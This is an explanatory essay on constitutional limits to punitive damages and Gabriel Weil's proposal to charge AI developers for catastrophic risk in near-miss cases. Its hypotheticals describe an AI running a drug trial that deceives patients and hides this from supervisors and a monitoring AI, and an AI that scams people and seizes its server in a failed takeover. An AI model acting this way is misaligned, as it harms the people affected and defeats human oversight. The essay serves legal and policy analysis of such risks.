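# Punitive damages scaled to catastrophic AI risk and the constitutional limits on their size

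## What are punitive damages, and how does the Constitution limit their size?

Punitive damages are money that a losing defendant in a civil lawsuit must pay beyond compensation for the plaintiff's losses. They are meant to punish the defendant and discourage similar conduct. In the United States, juries usually set the amount and judges may reduce it. Since the 1990s, judges have had to reduce some awards under the Constitution as well as state law, because the U.S. Supreme Court holds that a sufficiently large award violates the defendant's right to due process.

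Some legal scholars, especially Gabriel Weil, propose that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe, its developer should pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Those damages could be hundreds or thousands of times the harm done. But the Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the harm will satisfy due process.

### Compensation and punishment

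A plaintiff who wins a tort case, meaning a civil suit over a wrong such as fraud or careless injury, first collects compensatory damages. These cover the harm the plaintiff actually suffered, such as hospital bills, lost wages, a car's lost value, and often pain or distress. The jury decides the amount much as it decides any other question of fact. By contrast, *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Leatherman Tool Group, Inc.* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, treated punitive damages as "private fines" and the jury's decision to impose them as an expression of moral condemnation. The plaintiff usually keeps the punitive damages, although some states take a share.

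Ordinary carelessness is rarely enough for punitive damages. Under the Alabama statute of the early 1990s, a plaintiff had to prove oppression, fraud, wantonness or malice. The jury in *Cooper Industries* had to find either malice or a "reckless and outrageous indifference" to a highly unreasonable risk of harm.

*Punitive Damages in an Era of Consolidated Power* (Zubrzycki, 2020) traces punitive damages to two English cases from 1763, both about officials who had abused general warrants. In one, the king's ministers had ransacked the home of John Wilkes, a politician whose pamphlet had allegedly slandered the king. Wilkes recovered far more than his actual losses, and the award was expressly meant to punish the guilty and deter others. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the U.S. Supreme Court regarded such awards as a settled part of the common law and assumed that the jury should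 decide the amount.

After the verdict, the defendant can ask the trial judge to reduce the award. A judge who agrees will often let the plaintiff choose between a smaller sum and a new trial, a procedure called remittitur. Either side can then appeal. In *Honda Motor Co. v. Oberg* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that due process requires states to provide some judicial review of the size of a jury's punitive award.

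### How a private lawsuit became a constitutional question

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. It applies to punitive damages even in a suit between private parties, because the jury is applying the state's law, and the Supreme Court regards that as an exercise of state power just as much as passing a statute.

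Defendants first relied on the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. *Substantive Due Process Limits on Punitive Damages Awards* (Hubbard, 2008) follows the cases from 1989, when the Supreme Court refused to apply that ban to suits in which the government neither prosecutes nor takes a share of the money. Two years later, in *Pacific Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Haslip*, the Court accepted that the Due Process Clause limits punitive awards, but it upheld an award more than four times the compensatory damages. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million award in a case with only $19,000 in compensatory damages. For several years, the Court recognized a constitutional limit but had not yet found an award that exceeded it.

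The U.S. Supreme Court reads due process to limit the size of punitive damages, as well as the procedure for awarding them. One reason is that people are entitled to know in advance what conduct the state will punish and how severely. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Court was also concerned that punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal penalties, yet civil defendants lack the protections of a criminal trial, such as its higher standard of proof. Jurors typically get vague instructions and wide discretion, and evidence of a company's wealth may tempt them to punish it for being big and not local.

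Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas consistently maintained that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive awards. Spencer argues in *Due Process and Punitive Damages* that the Supreme Court's limits have no basis in due process law and replace the states' standards of punishment with the Court's own. In Spencer's view, due process requires proper jury instructions, wrongdoing worse than simple negligence, and a judge's review of both, but it does not cap the award at any particular size.

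### BMW v. Gore and the three guideposts

In January 1990 Ira Gore, a doctor in Birmingham, Alabama, bought a new BMW for a little over $40,000. Nine months later a detailer noticed that it had been repainted. Acid rain had apparently damaged the finish on the way from Germany. BMW's American distributor had a policy of selling repaired cars as new, without telling the dealer, if the repair cost no more than 3 percent of the suggested retail price. Repainting Gore's car had cost $601.37, or about 1.5 percent.

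Gore sued for fraud. A former BMW dealer testified that a repainted car was worth about a tenth less than an untouched one, which put the loss at $4,000. Gore also showed that BMW had sold 983 refinished cars as new across the country, 14 of them in Alabama, and asked the jury to multiply $4,000 by roughly a thousand cars. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled that the jury should not have counted sales in other states and reduced the punitive award to $2 million, but gave little explanation for that figure. Multiplying $4,000 by the 14 Alabama cars would have given $56,000. Shortly before Gore's trial, another Alabama jury had heard a very similar complaint about the same policy and awarded no punitive damages.

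The case reached Washington as the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). By five votes to four the justices held that $2 million was "grossly excessive", the first time they had struck down a punitive award for its size alone. They gave three guideposts for deciding when an award is too large:

1. Reprehensibility, or how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was. The Court called this perhaps the most important of the three.
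2. The ratio between the punitive damages and the harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff. In the simplest case this is punitive damages divided by compensatory damages.
3. Comparable penalties, meaning the civil or criminal sanctions that the law provides for similar misconduct.

All three factors favored BMW. The harm was purely economic, the paintwork did not affect the car's safety, and the company had followed a disclosure threshold as strict as any state statute's at the time, so a reasonable executive might have thought the policy lawful. The punitive award was 500 times the plaintiff's harm, and still 35 times the harm if one counted the losses of all 14 Alabama buyers. Nobody suggested that BMW's policy had threatened any buyer with greater harm. The maximum civil penalty under Alabama's deceptive trade practices law was $2,000, and a car distributor could not have learned from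 the statutes or earlier judgments that it was risking millions.

The justices said a ratio of 500 to 1 must "raise a suspicious judicial eyebrow", but they declined to set a single maximum ratio for all cases.

Two other parts of the Court's reasoning affect any award meant to change a company's behavior. Gore argued that only a large sum would make BMW drop its nationwide policy, and BMW had in fact dropped it five days after the verdict. The Court replied that this did not show a smaller sum would have failed. The Court also held that Alabama could protect its own consumers and economy but could not use punitive damages to impose its policy on other states, or to punish BMW for sales that were lawful where they took place and had no effect on Alabama. A state jury that bases an award on dangers far beyond the state's borders will have to take that restriction into account.

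The case went back to the Alabama Supreme Court, which offered Gore a choice between $50,000 and a new trial. The $50,000 was 12.5 times his loss and one-eightieth of the jury's award.

### State Farm v. Campbell and the single-digit range

*Gore* gave lower courts three criteria but no numerical guidance. The Court provided some seven years later, in a case with a much less sympathetic defendant.

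In 1981 Curtis Campbell tried to overtake six vans on a two-lane road in Utah. An oncoming driver swerved to avoid him and died in a crash that left a third driver permanently disabled. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, could have settled both claims for the policy limit of $50,000. State Farm went to trial instead, against the advice of one of its own investigators, and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. The jury found Campbell wholly at fault, and the judgment came to $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the amount above the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the couple put up "for sale" signs. It eventually paid the full judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith, fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

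At trial they presented evidence that State Farm had spent two decades running a national scheme to hold down payments on claims. The jury set their compensation at $2.6 million and added punitive damages of $145 million. The judge cut these sums to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court restored the full punitive award. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3, calling the case "neither close nor difficult".

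The opinion lists five factors for judging reprehensibility: whether the harm was physical rather than economic, whether the defendant showed reckless disregard for health or safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the harm came from malice or deceit rather than accident. State Farm had behaved badly by some of these measures. But the Court thought that the Utah courts had punished it for its conduct nationwide, much of which had nothing to do with the Campbells, and that due process does not let a court use one plaintiff's case to decide other people's hypothetical claims.

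The majority again refused to set a fixed limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensatory damages, but it came fairly close. It wrote that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" by a significant margin would be constitutional in practice, which puts the usual ceiling at roughly nine times the compensatory damages. It allowed for exceptions, such as when a particularly egregious act has caused only a small economic loss. When compensatory damages are substantial, however, a punitive award "perhaps only equal to compensatory damages" may be the most that due process permits. The Court considered the Campbells' $1 million substantial and thought a punitive award of about the same size was probably all that the facts would justify. For comparison, the most relevant civil penalty in Utah was a $10,000 fine for fraud.

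The Utah court had also reasoned that State Farm's conduct was so well hidden that the company would face punishment in at most one case in 50,000, so the rare award had to be large. That argument matters for any theory of deterrence, but the U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that a legislature could properly have set single-digit and 1-to-1 benchmarks, but that judges should not impose them on the states in the name of due process. The benchmarks are also less definite than they look. When the case went back to Utah, State Farm argued that it owed no more than the compensatory amount. In *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (2004), the Utah Supreme Court rejected this argument, reading the 1-to-1 remark as "words of prediction, not direction", and set the award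 at $9,018,780.75, nine times the Campbells' compensatory damages. Lower courts may still disagree. In May, Monsanto (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review a punitive award against it, describing a "widespread and entrenched" split over whether punitive damages may exceed compensatory damages that are already substantial, though the company has an interest in making the split look wide.

### Why a jury's reasoning gets little shelter

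Appellate judges defer to the jury on most questions about damages, but not when applying the constitutional limits on punitive damages, which makes those limits matter more. GPO's *Seventh Amendment* (2022), a chapter of the government's annotated Constitution, explains that the amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases at law and restricts courts' power to overturn a jury's findings of fact.

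*Cooper Industries* removed most of that protection from punitive awards. Cooper had advertised a new pocket tool with slightly altered photographs of a rival's, because its own was not ready yet. The jury awarded the rival, Leatherman, $50,000 in compensatory damages and $4.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 90 to 1. The federal appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion in letting the award stand, and decided that he had not. The U.S. Supreme Court held that appellate courts must instead decide for themselves, without deference to the trial judge's conclusion, whether an award is unconstitutionally large. The justices reasoned that gross excessiveness is a vague idea that takes on meaning only as courts apply it case by case, and that fresh review helps keep the results consistent.

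Leatherman replied that the Seventh Amendment stood in the way. The Court's answer was that the size of a punitive award is not a fact for a jury to find. It considered one theory on which it might be. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell had proposed setting punitive damages by a formula:

punitive damages = harm × (chance of escaping liability ÷ chance of being found liable)

If a wrongdoer gets caught one time in four, the fraction is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. A harm of $100,000 then calls for $300,000 in punitive damages, and the total of $400,000 makes up for the three times in four when the wrongdoer pays nothing. On this approach, the right award depends on a probability, which looks much like a fact. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the idea may be attractive as abstract policy, but juries do not normally engage in "such a finely tuned exercise of deterrence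 calibration", and deterrence is not the only purpose of punitive damages.

An appellate court must still accept the findings about what the defendant did unless they are clearly wrong, but it need not accept the jury's view of how much money those findings justify. Hubbard notes that state supreme courts have generally treated fresh review as a constitutional requirement for them too, although one could argue that it binds only federal judges because *Cooper Industries* began in a federal court.

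As a result, the appeals court in Leatherman reconsidered the $4.5 million it had previously upheld and reduced it to $500,000. Trial judges also feel pressure to reduce awards. Zubrzycki describes a federal judge who believed that the Supreme Court's decisions required a cut from $9 billion to $37 million in a case about a drug company that had allegedly hidden a cancer risk for twelve years. In July 2026, according to Mealey's *California Panel Reduces $6.5M Punitive Damages Award In Wildfire Coverage Dispute* (2026), a state appeals court agreed with a jury that an insurer had acted in bad faith and owed punitive damages, but found the amount "constitutionally excessive".

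## Why would an award for catastrophic AI risk be hundreds of times the harm done?

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, would base punitive damages on the harm a catastrophe would have caused, multiplied by its probability. If an AI system injures a few people but could have killed a million, even a tiny probability of those deaths can make the expected harm hundreds of times greater than the harm from the injuries.

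Weil set out the proposal in January 2024 in a draft article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027 as "Closing the AI Accountability Gap". Weil also explained the formula and the main example in shorter pieces for AI researchers and general readers.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

A company that builds a dangerous product keeps the profits, while strangers bear part of the risk. Tort law reduces that imbalance by making the company pay for the injuries it causes. If it expects to pay in full, the company has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability.

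Liability stops working when the harm is larger than the company and its insurers could pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) calls such a risk uninsurable. A verdict for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damages unpaid. If a worse disaster destroyed the courts or caused human extinction, no one could sue at all.

The limit of insurable risk is unclear. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil said that current policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, although the draft article used a threshold of $1 trillion. U.S. regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion would cover about a thousand deaths. Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by buying more insurance. If a developer could get a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages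 would cover harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would enter the punitive calculation.

Economists had studied the underlying difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, calls it the judgment-proof problem. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society is best off when the company minimizes

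x + p(x)h

But a company with assets *y*, smaller than *h*, can lose only *y*. Under strict liability, which makes it pay for harm without proof that it was careless, the company will minimize x + p(x)y instead and spend too little on care.

A 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $2 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance can lose no more than that $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It would turn down a $500 million precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent expected harm worth four times its cost.

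### Collecting the money earlier

Weil proposes charging for the risk of catastrophe in near-miss cases. These are lawsuits over a harm that the defendant can pay for, but that came about in a way that suggests an uninsurable catastrophe could have happened instead. Weil describes the charge as pulling forward a liability that no court could enforce after the catastrophe.

The main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining instead of reporting the problem. It hides its conduct from its human supervisors and from a second AI assigned to monitor it. The patients become seriously ill and sue.

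The injuries are limited partly because the developer was lucky. The developer presumably would not have released the system without believing it would follow instructions. Since that belief was wrong, the developer could hardly have been confident that the deception would stop at one drug trial. A system with more ambitious goals, or a better understanding of its own situation, might have behaved well until it could do much more damage. In the AXRP interview, Weil accepted that the risk would be smaller if the developer could show good reason to believe the system's goals were narrow, but he doubted that many developers could show this.

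Weil also gives the example of a failed attempt to take control. An AI system might scam people online to build up resources, and even take over the server it runs on, before its operators shut it down. The victims could sue over their own losses, and the court could then award punitive damages for the larger danger.

### What Weil changes in Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier

The formula the Supreme Court discussed in *Cooper Industries* makes up for the times a wrongdoer escapes liability. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In Shavell's simpler statement of the rule, total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay.

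Weil also wants a company's expected payments to equal the harm it should expect to cause. But Weil's award would cover a catastrophe that nobody has suffered, while the multiplier makes up for injuries that have happened. If ten communities have polluted water and nine never sue, for example, the award to the tenth covers the harm to all ten.

The original formula also can't be applied directly to such a catastrophe, because it divides by the chance of collecting damages, which is zero after an extinction. So Weil has to attach the punitive damages to a smaller event that a court can deal with. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) acknowledges that there was no precedent for calculating punitive damages from unrealized risks.

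Charging a company for the risk it takes, instead of the harm it causes, may not change its incentives much. Shavell shows that a company will take the right amount of care if it pays the average harm its conduct would produce, whatever harm actually results. If a company pays $2 billion each time it takes a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, it pays the same, on average, as if it paid $1 trillion once in every 500 times, and it can survive the $2 billion payments. But the charge has to be about right. Shavell notes that if expected payments exceed expected harm, companies will spend too much on precautions and do too little of the useful activity.

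Courts may not accept these arguments. Weil pointed out in the AXRP interview that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice on the ordinary multiplier. They also generally require malice or recklessness before allowing punitive damages, which is one reason Weil expects legislatures to be more promising than courts.

### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that each plaintiff should receive:

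S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- **N** is the total expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes that the defendant's conduct might have caused.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total expected harm from the same conduct that courts could make the defendant pay for.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
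- **EA** is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

The first fraction divides N among the plaintiffs according to how badly they were hurt. The second gives more to those whose injuries had more to do with the catastrophic danger. If the average elasticity is weighted by the size of each injury, the shares add up to N.

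Dividing both sides by CP gives the ratio that a reviewing court would look at:

S ÷ CP = (N ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

The ratio is high whenever the catastrophe risked was large compared with the harm done, so a luckier outcome makes the award look more disproportionate. If the AI system in the drug trial had injured one patient instead of a hundred, while posing the same danger to everyone else, the ratio would be a hundred times higher.

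Weil includes elasticity because a developer can avoid lawsuits without making its system much safer. It might train the system to avoid the kinds of deception that lead to claims, while leaving it just as likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher. Weil wants the largest awards to be for injuries that are hard to prevent without also reducing the catastrophic risk, so that a developer trying only to save money will still do useful safety work.

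I'm not sure the formula fully achieves this, because it uses only relative elasticity.

The ratio EP ÷ EA divides the total among plaintiffs without lowering it. If every injury had the same weak connection to the catastrophe, the ratio would equal 1 for everyone and the developer would still owe the whole of N. In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil described a stricter test that would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the injury also reduced the uninsurable risk. That test would require a measure of absolute elasticity, which the formula lacks. A developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing every compensable injury while leaving the catastrophic risk in place, as Weil acknowledges.

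### The clinical trial in numbers

Weil supposes that 100 patients each suffered $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk, N, is therefore $2 billion. If the patients split this equally, each receives $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times their compensatory damages.

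At nine times compensatory damages, the top of the Supreme Court's usual range, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the expected harm.

The ratio changes with the elasticity. Suppose half the patients fell ill because the system had tricked them into joining, and the other half because it had made an ordinary dosing error. Fixing the dosing error would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If the relative elasticity for the dosing-error patients was 0.5, each of them would receive $10 million, a ratio of 100 to 1. If it was 1.5 for the deceived patients, each of them would receive $30 million. The total would still be $2 billion.

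The figures get much larger if the catastrophe is extinction. Weil uses a one-in-a-million chance. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. If punitive damages were set at that amount and compensatory damages were still $10 million, the ratio would be 8,000 to 1, and each patient would receive $800 million in punitive damages. These figures leave out any value for future generations.

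Existing law might not value those deaths at $10 million each. As Weil explained to AXRP, relatives in almost every state can sue for what they lost when someone died, but not for the value of the life to the person who died. If courts applied this rule literally, a quick and painless extinction would produce no damages, because it would leave no relatives. Weil doubts that a court otherwise persuaded by the proposal would apply the rule so literally, but would like states to amend their wrongful death laws.

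The size of the award also depends on how the court measures CT. The 200-to-1 figure treats the near miss as certain to happen. If only one release in ten would have led to the injuries in the drug trial, CT would be $1 million, because Weil defines it as expected harm. The ratio would rise to 2,000 to 1, and the total punitive award to $20 billion. But Weil also says that CT should be fairly easy to estimate, because the court can look at how much harm the system actually did. Using that figure would keep the award at $2 billion, but a developer with a one in ten chance of paying it would expect to lose only $200 million. To charge for the full risk, the court would have to multiply the award by ten, as Polinsky and Shavell would for a polluter who usually escapes liability.

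The proposal depends on near misses being fairly common. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount, or $10 trillion if that maximum is $10 billion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion, far too little to cover the worst risks. Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be that rare, but concedes that if they are, governments may need other tools, such as requiring approval before release.

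### Could a jury estimate the risk?

The size of the award depends almost entirely on N, which nobody can look up. Weil suggests estimating it from tests of the AI model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that it is capable of doing so, and then the probability that it would if it could. A 4 percent chance of being capable and a 5 percent chance of acting on it would give the 0.2 percent in the drug trial example. Multiplying each combined probability by the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum for N, since the evaluators will not have thought of every possible catastrophe. They could also look for general warning signs, such as a tendency to seek power or resist being shut down.

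The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system, using the information that the developer had or should have had. This is hard because the incident itself suggests that the system was more dangerous than people had thought, but also makes a catastrophe less likely, since the developer will probably withdraw the system. Weil says that evaluators may use the incident to decide which dangers to study, but should not let it change their probability estimates.

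The most obvious objection is that jurors can't estimate the risk reliably, and small disagreements about probability have large effects on the award. If one expert puts the risk in the drug trial case at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent, the award could be $200 million or $20 billion.

Research on mock juries gives some reason for concern about having jurors apply Weil's formula. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews a 2002 book that reported about twenty experiments. Jurors mostly shared moral intuitions about how bad the conduct was, but their awards were erratic, and deliberation made the awards both larger and more variable. Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost and seemed unwilling or unable to follow instructions. These experiments did not test Weil's formula, but it is more demanding than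 most jury instructions.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states it. A regulator deciding how strict to make a rule must also estimate the risk, and must do so earlier than a jury would. The jury will at least have seen how a particular system failed, and will hear from experts on both sides. In the AXRP interview, Weil added that juries don't need to be precise, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. Random errors do little harm as long as awards are not consistently too high or too low.

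The comparison with regulators is fair, but the jury's advantage is smaller than it first appears. If jurors must judge the risk as of the release date, they can use the failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known. Weil made roughly that distinction in the interview and warned against updating too much, but jurors who have just heard from a hundred sick patients may struggle to maintain it.

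The point about random errors is also less reassuring if deliberation pushes awards upward. A developer that measured a 0.2 percent risk and released the system anyway would have done what the mock jurors in Viscusi's study punished, so developers might decide not to measure the risk at all. Weil's test partly addresses this by counting what the developer should have known, but plaintiffs would then have to prove that without the developer's own measurements.

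To limit the discretion of judges and juries, the economist Robin Hanson has proposed increasing punitive damages by a fixed formula for each item a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed arbitrary and that many of the items were matters of degree, so jurors would still have a lot of discretion. But he was open to a legislature adopting a fixed formula if someone could find one that tracked the risk well and had terms easier to estimate.

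### Does strict liability fail when a developer could go bankrupt?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, argues that strict liability is a poor way to prevent very large harms. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer with less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways to release a model. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

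A negligence rule makes a developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that this rule gives the developer a reason to be careful even when the potential harm far exceeds its assets, because good precautions might persuade a jury that it owes nothing. The rule also gives the developer's lawyers a better argument for safety to make to its executives.

The strength of this incentive can be checked with Ramakrishnan's second example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programs. The first three columns below give Ramakrishnan's figures. The fourth adds the cost of each program to the developer's expected loss of its $5 billion. The fifth adds to that total a near-miss award for the full expected harm, assuming a near miss is certain.

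| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost with a near-miss award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | about $2.1 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | about $1.1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | about $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability alone, the basic program is cheapest for the developer, even though the comprehensive one is much better for society. A negligence rule does somewhat better. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which beats the $60 million cost of the basic program. But it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive program to avoid that $60 million. This fits Shavell's general result that negligence preserves the incentive to take care only if the company's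 assets are not too far below the harm.

Near-miss awards would make the comprehensive program the cheapest choice. They would also solve the problem in the first example, where the expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. A developer with several hundred billion dollars could pay either amount, so it would expect to save $40 billion by choosing the safer release.

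Weil agrees with Ramakrishnan that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care if it gets larger. They don't have to disagree about negligence either, because a court could add a near-miss award after finding a developer careless, and Weil would allow such awards under either liability rule. But Ramakrishnan thinks no form of liability gives developers enough reason to prevent harms that would bankrupt them, and calls for regulation before release.

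Near-miss awards solve the insolvency problem only if developers expect near misses and can afford the awards. A developer with $50 billion in assets could not pay an $80 billion award for creating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. It would have no financial reason to avoid doubling that chance, because a $160 billion award would also bankrupt it.

Very large awards might make developers more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI developer, for example, could race to build a more powerful system before the court enters judgment. Ramakrishnan is describing a company that has already caused enormous harm, but a developer could have the same incentive after a $10 million injury if it faced an $80 billion award.

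## Is the single-digit ratio a rule or a presumption?

The simplest argument for Weil's awards is that the Supreme Court has never set a maximum ratio. It has said only that few awards far above nine to one will be lawful, and lower courts have upheld some awards that high. Weil acknowledges that courts worried about due process are reluctant to allow high multiples, but adds that "some precedents do support this practice".

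That is correct, but the awards judges upheld were much smaller than the ones Weil proposes, and the judges' reasons mostly don't apply to near-miss cases.

### What the Court left open

In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that it had "consistently rejected" the idea that a "simple mathematical formula" marks the constitutional limit. It then described three situations that could justify a higher ratio than usual:

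- A particularly egregious act has caused only a small economic loss.
- The injury is hard to detect.
- The harm is not economic and is hard to value in money.

The U.S. Supreme Court repeated all three exceptions in *Campbell*. It heavily qualified its statement about single-digit ratios, writing that "few" awards that exceed the range "to a significant degree" will be lawful "in practice". The justices supported this statement with their 1991 remark that four to one might be close to the constitutional limit, and with some 700 years of statutes providing for double, triple or quadruple damages. They called these ratios "instructive" but not binding.

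The Court used the word "presumption" about a much higher ratio, saying it had no doubt that there was one against a 145-to-1 award in the context of the Campbells' case. So a plaintiff needs a good reason for a 12-to-1 award, but probably has to overcome a presumption against a 145-to-1 award.

Weil's 200-to-1 clinical trial award is in the second group. Its ratio falls between the 145 to 1 that the Court rejected in *Campbell* and the 500 to 1 that it rejected in *Gore*. The 526-to-1 award the Court upheld in 1993 offers little support for Weil's, because the Court later explained that the relevant ratio was no more than 10 to 1 once it counted the harm the defendant had threatened.

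### Bedbugs at 37 to 1

In November 2000, bedbugs bit a brother and sister staying at a Motel 6 in downtown Chicago. Two years earlier, an exterminator had found bedbugs in several rooms and offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. By the summer of 2000, managers admitted they had a "major problem", and desk clerks had instructions to call the insects "ticks". The motel gave the siblings a room it had marked not to be rented until treated, on a night when 190 of its 191 rooms were occupied.

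In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.*, the jury awarded each plaintiff $5,000 in compensatory damages and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2 to 1. The company argued that due process allowed no more than $20,000 each in punitive damages, four times the compensatory damages. Posner (2003), writing for a federal appeals court six months after *Campbell*, upheld the full award. He noted that the Supreme Court had not laid down a 4-to-1 or single-digit rule, and said that such a rule would be unreasonable.

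Posner decided how high the ratio could go by considering the purpose of punitive damages. The harm was slight, and it was hard to value because much of it was emotional. The motel may also have profited by hiding the infestation, because refunds could cost less than closing the building to fumigate it. Like Polinsky and Shavell, Posner wanted the punishment to make up for the times a wrongdoer isn't caught.

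The cost of suing mattered too. The company's proposed limit would have capped the two claims at a combined $50,000. The company had a net worth of $1.6 billion and was contesting everything, so the guests might have struggled to find a lawyer willing to take the case for a share of the award. Posner also compared the award with the available penalties. The criminal fine for reckless conduct was only $2,500, but Chicago could have revoked the hotel's license, which would have cost the company far more than the punitive damages.

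None of these reasons leads to a ratio of 37 in particular. Posner conceded that the jury's figure was arbitrary, but said the court's job was "to police a range, not a point". He noticed that $5,000 plus $186,000 comes to $191,000, or $1,000 for each room in the motel. If the jurors were counting rooms, they may have been punishing the motel for what it did to other guests. The Supreme Court later ruled, in 2007, that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

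The opinion is also less useful to Weil because Posner wrote that the reasons for high ratios "fade" when plaintiffs seek punitive damages for "billion-dollar oil spills and other huge economic injuries".

### A tobacco award at 97 to 1

*Williams v. Philip Morris* is a better precedent for Weil because the award was much larger and the plaintiff's loss was not small. Jesse Williams, a longtime smoker, died of lung cancer in 1997, and his widow, Mayola, sued Philip Morris in Oregon for negligence and fraud. Butler's *Remanded in Light of State Farm v. Campbell*, a legal commentary on the case, reports that the jury awarded $21,485.80 for economic losses, $800,000 for other harm, and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 96.7 to 1.

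As Hubbard recounts, the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $32 million, but Oregon's court of appeals restored the full $79.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court told the Oregon courts to reconsider in light of *Campbell*. In 2006 the Oregon Supreme Court upheld the full amount again.

The $800,000 made it hard to treat this as a case of small harm, and the Oregon court instead relied mainly on how badly Philip Morris had behaved. In a passage quoted by the legal blog Trial Ad Notes (2006), the court reasoned that single-digit ratios "may mark the boundary in ordinary cases", but that the other two guideposts can outweigh concern about a double-digit ratio. It did not consider this case ordinary. JURIST's *Philip Morris punitive damages ruling [OR SC]* (2006) reproduces the court's finding of a "near-half-century scheme to defraud" smokers, during which the company knew for at least two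 decades that it was killing some of them.

In 2007, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back because of the jury instructions, without deciding whether the award was too large. FindLaw's *The Oregon Supreme Court Once Again Affirms a Blockbuster Punitive Damages Award* argues that the justices chose a narrow procedural ground and so avoided deciding whether a ratio of about 100 to 1 was too high. The Oregon court then upheld the award a third time, on a point of state procedure. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Dismisses Philip Morris USA Inc. v. Williams* (2009) explains that, under this rule, a party can't challenge a judge's refusal to give its proposed jury instruction unless the instruction was clear and correct.

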